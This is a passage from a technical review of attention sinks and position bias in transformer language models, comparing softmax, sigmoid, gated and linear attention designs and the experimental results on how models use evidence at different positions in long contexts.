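The architecture may bias a model toward certain positions, but training determines how far the model needs to overcome that bias. Chowdhury attributes U-shaped influence to the architecture, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues, but in the swap test on small networks, accuracy became U-shaped only when the training data favored both ends.

In 2025, Nikolaus Salvatore, Hao Wang and Qiong Zhang explained the "lost in the middle" effect mainly by the training task, describing it as an emergent property of the task's information retrieval demands. If most training examples reward the use of recent text, for instance, a model should become better at using recent text even if its architecture can reach every position equally well. On this account, the model's weaker use of text in the middle is learned and could change with the task.

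That prediction can be tested by changing the training data and keeping the architecture, and *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports such an experiment. Its hypothesis is that ordinary long-context training doesn't teach a model that any position can hold crucial information. The researchers trained Mistral-7B further on synthetic questions about contexts of 4K to 32K tokens. Some answers depended on a single segment of about 128 tokens, and others required combining two or more segments. The resulting FILM-7B lost much less information from the middle of the context in tests with documents, code and structured data.

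The improvement shows that a causal transformer can learn to use the middle of its context better than it does after ordinary training. It doesn't establish what caused the lower accuracy there, since extra training might compensate for an architectural bias just as well as for a gap in the data. Instruction tuning isn't a necessary cause, because Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped accuracy curve in MPT-30B both before and after tuning. Tuning reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4.

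### Which positions lose under full attention

The weakest position for evidence depends on both the model and the input length. The table covers evidence at different positions in an input that stays entirely in the cache.

| Models | Input | Weakest position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20 documents | middle, 22 points below the start |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 documents | positions far from the end |
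| Llama 3 8B | 5 to 15 texts, five languages | end, by 2 to 9 points compared with the start |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 to 15 texts, five languages | no clear loser |
| Six open models of 24 to 70 billion parameters | up to half of the window | usually the middle |
| The same six models | nearly full window | start, or start and middle about equally |
| GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 | 20 documents in English | gap of 2 to 3 points, possibly noise |

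GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.2 have access to their full input, but OpenAI hasn't published their attention design, so they may not use full attention in every layer. The Llama and Qwen2.5 results are therefore a safer guide to the effects of full attention. In those models, early evidence has an advantage only in short and medium inputs, if at all, and when the window is nearly full, it is the evidence the models are most likely to miss. Neither the 2023 curves nor the nearly flat 2026 curves show whether the newest frontier models behave the same way at several hundred thousand tokens, which is still an open question.

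## Removing the sink and what that does to position bias

If the attention sink causes models to favor evidence at one end of the context, a model without a sink should use its context more evenly. Many recent models use one of several methods to weaken the sink or move it off the text. But their published long-context scores are mostly averages over all positions, so it is hard to tell from them how evenly these models use their context.

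### A learned term in the softmax denominator

Heads need a sink largely because ordinary softmax weights must sum to one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models loosen this requirement by giving each head a learned number *b*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the term lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards *b*'s share of the attention before adding up the value vectors, and doesn't rescale the remaining weights. The zero sink that Xiao and colleagues tested is the special case *b* = 0.

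Suppose *b* is 2 and a head has four visible tokens. If one token scores 4 and the others 0, the four together receive 0.89 of the weight. If all four score 0, they receive 0.35, and if all four score −5, they receive 0.004. Lowering every score by the same amount can therefore turn the head off, whereas in an ordinary softmax it would leave the weights unchanged.

However, the learned number doesn't adapt to the length of the text. A head needs *b* = ln *n* to leave half of its weight unused when *n* tokens all score 0. This makes *b* 4.9 for the 128-token window in half of GPT-OSS's layers and 11.8 for the full context of 131,072 tokens in the other half. A head that works at both short and long range must therefore lower the scores of irrelevant tokens as the text grows. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) likewise notes that the learned term gives only limited control over the weights.

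This design should move the sink off the text rather than abolish it, since the tokens' weights and the unused share still sum to one, but in practice some of the sink stays on the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) plots sinks and massive activations in GPT-OSS-20B and finds that sink strength rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because the window layers have less access to the first token. The learned term has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant signal to the hidden state. The paper suggests that the model may use the beginning-of-sequence token for that instead, but doesn't test this.

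### Weights without a fixed total

Sigmoid attention drops the shared denominator altogether:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

With sigmoid attention, a token that scores −7 gets a weight of 0.0009 regardless of the other tokens' scores, so a head with nothing to add can give every token a weight near zero. This removes the need for a sink, and the sink almost disappeared in Gu and colleagues' models of up to a billion parameters.

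Without normalization, nothing limits the total attention weight. A thousand tokens with a score of −7 each have a combined weight of 0.9, and 100,000 have a combined weight of 91. In a long context, irrelevant tokens can therefore outweigh the one relevant token, unless their value vectors cancel out or the head learns to give them even lower scores.

### A gate on the head's output

The third design leaves the softmax alone and scales what comes out of it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output *o*<sub>i</sub> of a head by a gate computed from the current token's normalized hidden state *x*<sub>i</sub>:

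$$o'_i = \sigma(x_i W)\odot o_i$$

*W* is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A simpler version gates the whole head with a single number. With a gate of 0.05, the head adds a twentieth of its normal output. The head would have to give 95 percent of its attention to a sink with a value vector of zero to get the same effect.

The attention weights still sum to one, and the surplus attention still has to go to some token. But the gate shrinks the head's output wherever that attention goes, so the head no longer needs any token with a harmless value vector to serve as a sink.

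Qiu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants. The table covers a model that has 15 billion parameters, uses 2.5 billion of them per token, and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The mean gate value is how far open the gate is on average.

| Design | Mean gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
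| Gate for each coordinate | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One gate value per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The less successful gates are the best evidence for why the sink forms. The sink remains almost intact with a gate that can't close below one half, or with a fixed gate, which can't open for one token and close for the next. A gate shared by all heads can't turn off one head while leaving another on. A gate on the value vectors depends on the earlier token rather than the attending token, so it can't turn off a head for a single query. The sink nearly disappears only when each head can be turned off separately for each token, as one would expect if the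 sink's function was to turn heads off.

Gating does not remove the sink completely. If the test texts were as long as the 4,096-token training sequences, an even share would average about 0.2 percent, so the first token's 4.8 percent is still more than 20 times as much. But the reduction makes a large difference for streaming. Evicting a token that holds 46.7 percent of a head's attention multiplies the remaining weights by 1.88, while evicting one that holds 4.8 percent multiplies them by 1.05. A gated model should therefore depend much less on keeping its first token in the cache.

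When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs vary together in a shared pattern. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, recorded such patterns before and after the gate in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. The gate left only 4 to 5 percent of a pattern's energy (its squared size), whether or not the pattern followed attention to the sink. After they corrected for the shrinkage common to all tokens, the patterns most closely tied to the sink kept 74 percent of their strength and the others kept 95 percent. They stress this selective effect, but by their own figures it is small compared with the general shrinkage.

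### Does gating make a better model?

Qiu and colleagues found that nearly every gate lowered perplexity, and extra parameters don't explain the improvement. A gate with one value per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.79, while adding 201 million parameters as more query heads reached only 5.95. The gate also let models train at learning rates where models without it failed.

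Removing the sink can't explain all of these gains, because the gate that stays above 0.5 keeps the sink and still lowers perplexity from 6.03 to 5.90. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act as one linear step, and the gate puts a nonlinear operation between them.

The advantage may also shrink with longer training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.50 to 7.40 after 400 billion tokens, and from 6.18 to 6.13 in a run of 3.5 trillion. In a comparison by Peng and colleagues, gated attention did no better than a standard transformer with the same number of extra parameters in its feed-forward layers, but their own methods for making the sink form early did better than that transformer.

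### What the RULER gain says about position

The most-cited long-context result comes from RULER, the retrieval tasks mentioned earlier. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32K tokens. They then extended the models to 128K with YaRN, which rescales rotary encoding so that a model accepts longer inputs. The table gives average scores.

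| Model | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before YaRN | 88.9 | 83.2 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Gated, before YaRN | 90.6 | 84.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| Ordinary, after YaRN | 82.9 | 61.2 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gated, after YaRN | 88.1 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

At 128K tokens, the gated model leads by 27 points. At 32K, the two models are level before YaRN rescales the position encoding and 35 points apart afterward. Because the input length is the same, the gap reflects how well each model performs after the encoding changes, not how well it handles long text. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model uses its sink to regulate attention and that rescaling disrupts this, whereas the gate doesn't depend on the encoding. They also infer that the sink may not hurt long-context performance within the trained length.

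None of these scores shows where in the text the gain occurred. A model that scores 58.8 at every depth has the same average as one that scores 26.4 in the first third, 60 in the middle and 90 in the last. Only a very high average rules out large differences between depths. If five equally weighted depths average 95, none can score below 75, but if they average 58.8, one could score zero.

At 32K, removing the sink raised the average score by only 0.3 points. It may have made the model better at finding evidence in the middle, but if so, it must have made it worse somewhere else, so it can't have brought the weak positions up to the level of the strong ones without loss.

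### Current models with gates and linear layers

Gated attention moved into large models quickly. According to Kim and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines it with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) copies this layout in small models. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* also describes gated attention in both the local and global layers of Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B.

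The largest example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts about a million tokens. Moonshot's model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, another form of linear attention. The other 24 use gated multi-head latent attention, which is softmax attention with a compressed cache and a gate on the output. SGLang's description of the model confirms the output gate. Kimi (2026), the announcement of the model, credits these gated layers with better "attention selectivity" but gives no measurements of sinks.

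A linear attention layer keeps a matrix *S* of fixed size instead of a growing cache. In simplified form, it updates the matrix at each token and reads from it with a query:

$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(\gamma_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The factors γ, between zero and one, make old content fade. Kimi Delta Attention also removes outdated content from the matrix before writing to it. Such a layer does not compute weights that must sum to one, so it does not need a sink.

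This design can still favor some positions over others. If a channel of the matrix has a constant factor of 0.999, a token's contribution shrinks to 37 percent of its original size after 1,000 tokens and to less than 0.01 percent after 10,000. The factors depend on the input, and a trained model can keep some of them closer to one, but the design tends to favor recent text. The 24 gated layers probably handle most of the exact recall of distant evidence, as full-attention layers do in models with sliding windows.

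Kimi K3 also has no position encoding anywhere, as Raschka notes. In the swap test described earlier, small networks without position encoding preferred the first position most strongly. The causal mask in Kimi K3's global layers may therefore bias the model toward the start while its linear layers bias it toward the end, and the design alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger. Kimi K3 scores 74.7 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this score is also an average.

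The design changed in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared in November 2026. Its 24 global layers keep the gate but no longer attend to the whole text. Instead, a learned component selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, or about 0.2 percent of a million-token context, so the position of evidence could now also affect whether the model selects it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another developer's model, with 250 billion parameters, that also alternates linear and softmax layers and has no position encoding.

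### The SinkProbe experiments

Rizwan and colleagues measured sinks and position effects together using their SinkProbe tests, which record sink mass, the largest activations and accuracy at different depths. They tested four designs of about a million parameters each, training each one three times from different random seeds. One design is the ordinary softmax model described earlier, and another adds a gate. The other two imitate Kimi K3, with three linear layers for every gated softmax layer. One of these also has attention residuals, which let a layer weight the outputs of earlier blocks of layers instead of receiving their plain sum.

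Each text contained four key-value pairs among filler symbols and ended with a question about one key. Guessing among all possible values gives 8.3 percent accuracy, and guessing among the four values in the text gives 25 percent. During training, the models had to predict every next symbol as well as the answer, except in a control where the ordinary design had to predict only the answer.

The table gives results at 96 tokens, the length used in training. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

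| Model | Sink mass | Largest activation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.6% ± 19.8 | 75 | 32.0% |
| Softmax, trained on answers only | 4.9% ± 0.3 | 26 | 33.3% |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1% ± 17.5 | 36 | 28.1% |
| Hybrid | 18.3% ± 10.3 | 98 | 6.0% |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 20.2% ± 18.0 | 39 | 5.7% |

The study's firmest result comes from the control, a model trained only on answers. It has practically no sink when compared with the exact even share at this length, 4.4 percent, and this held for all three seeds. This fits the idea that a sink forms when a model must produce an output at many positions where its heads have nothing useful to attend to. In a single trial run, making more of the filler unpredictable also raised sink mass from 9.5 to 43.8 percent.

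The sink seems to require both a task that often leaves heads with nothing to do and attention weights that must sum to one. Rizwan and colleagues attribute it to the training objective and not the architecture, but that is too strong, because Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models also had to predict every token and formed almost no sink. The two softmax models' equal accuracy is only weak evidence that the sink is useless for retrieval, because neither scored far above the 25 percent achievable without retrieval.

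Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the gated and ungated models is inconclusive. The ungated model's sink mass ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent between training runs, far more than the average difference of 5.5 points between the two designs. The gate also stayed mostly open, with a mean value of 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model. This agrees well with the larger experiment, where a gate with a mean of 0.65 left 45.1 percent of attention on the first token, so adding a gate is evidently not enough unless the model learns to use it.

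The hybrids never learned the task and scored below chance, so their results provide no evidence about position bias. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the failure to leaving out the step that removes outdated content from the matrix.

### Sink mass and position bias in SinkProbe

Rizwan and colleagues also tested the two softmax models on texts up to eight times as long as those in training. The table gives each model's recency gap, which is its accuracy for evidence in the last quarter of the text minus its accuracy for evidence in the first quarter, in percentage points. A negative gap means the model did better with early evidence.

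| Length | Sink mass, softmax | Sink mass, gated | Gap, softmax | Gap, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 31.6% | 26.1% | −10.9 | −15.9 |
| 192 | 23.9% | 21.1% | +6.4 | −6.6 |
| 384 | 18.3% | 16.0% | +1.0 | +10.3 |
| 768 | 12.6% | 10.3% | +15.2 | +0.2 |

As inputs get longer, the sink's share of attention falls, but its ratio to the share it would get if attention were spread evenly rises. The gap between early and late evidence doesn't closely follow either measure. It varies irregularly, but overall it shifts from favoring early evidence at the trained length to favoring late evidence at longer lengths. Veseli and colleagues saw a similar decline for early evidence in large models as inputs filled the context window.

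Rizwan and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks and position bias are separate problems. They add that at 768 tokens, the gated model has the smaller sink but leans more strongly toward the end. Which model leans more depends on how the text is divided. Between the first and last tenths, accuracy rises by about 28 points in the gated model and 21 in the ungated one. Between the first and last quarters, it rises by only 0.2 points in the gated model and 15.2 in the ungated one. Accuracy at each depth was measured on only 96 test sequences, with a margin of about 9 points either way. At 96 tokens, the gap between early and late accuracy in the ungated model had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across seeds. Sinks and position bias may well be independent, but the results from these models are too noisy to establish it.

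SinkProbe also estimates the size of Kimi K3's cache without relying on the small models. At a million tokens, Rizwan and colleagues put it at about 24 GiB, compared with 2,581 GiB for a model of the same depth with ordinary keys and values in every layer. Most of this saving comes from compression. On their assumptions, each compressed softmax layer needs 1 GiB, so a model with 93 such layers and no linear layers would need 93 GiB. Compression therefore shrinks the cache by a factor of about 28, and the linear layers shrink it by a further factor of about 4.

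### Stronger tests of the link

Rizwan and colleagues have decided in advance how they will test the released Kimi K3, at seven lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens. They plan to compare it with an ordinary softmax model and a gated model without linear layers. They will count the sink as fixed if its mass stays below 5 percent at every length, and position bias as fixed if the gap stays within 5 points. The sink criterion is looser than it sounds because, at a million tokens, 5 percent is about 3,900 times the even share, although it would still leave 95 percent of the attention for the rest of the text.

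The best evidence that sinks affect the use of early text comes from Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, whose account of "lost in the middle" appeared in the previous section. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last few items. Disrupting the attention sinks eliminated the primacy effect in the first task and made the models worse at it, but had no effect on the second.

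This result suggests that sinks and position bias are not fully independent, but it has two weaknesses. First, the models recalled nearly all items at every position before the intervention, so primacy in the whole-list task mainly meant that they began their answers with the first items. Second, disrupting a sink in a trained model can damage other functions of the same attention layers, as the experiments on removing the beginning-of-sequence token showed, and the general drop in performance suggests that this happened here.

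Salvatore and colleagues also trained a recurrent network and T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions. The recurrent network recalled the start of the list best, while T5 showed no primacy. A model can therefore favor early items without a transformer's attention sink, and reading in one direction may matter more than the sink.

A cleaner test would be to train two models that differ only in the gate, confirm that the gate has learned to close, and compare accuracy at each position within the trained length. With accuracy near 70 percent, about 1,300 questions per position would be enough to measure the difference between the two models' start-to-end accuracy gaps to within 5 points.
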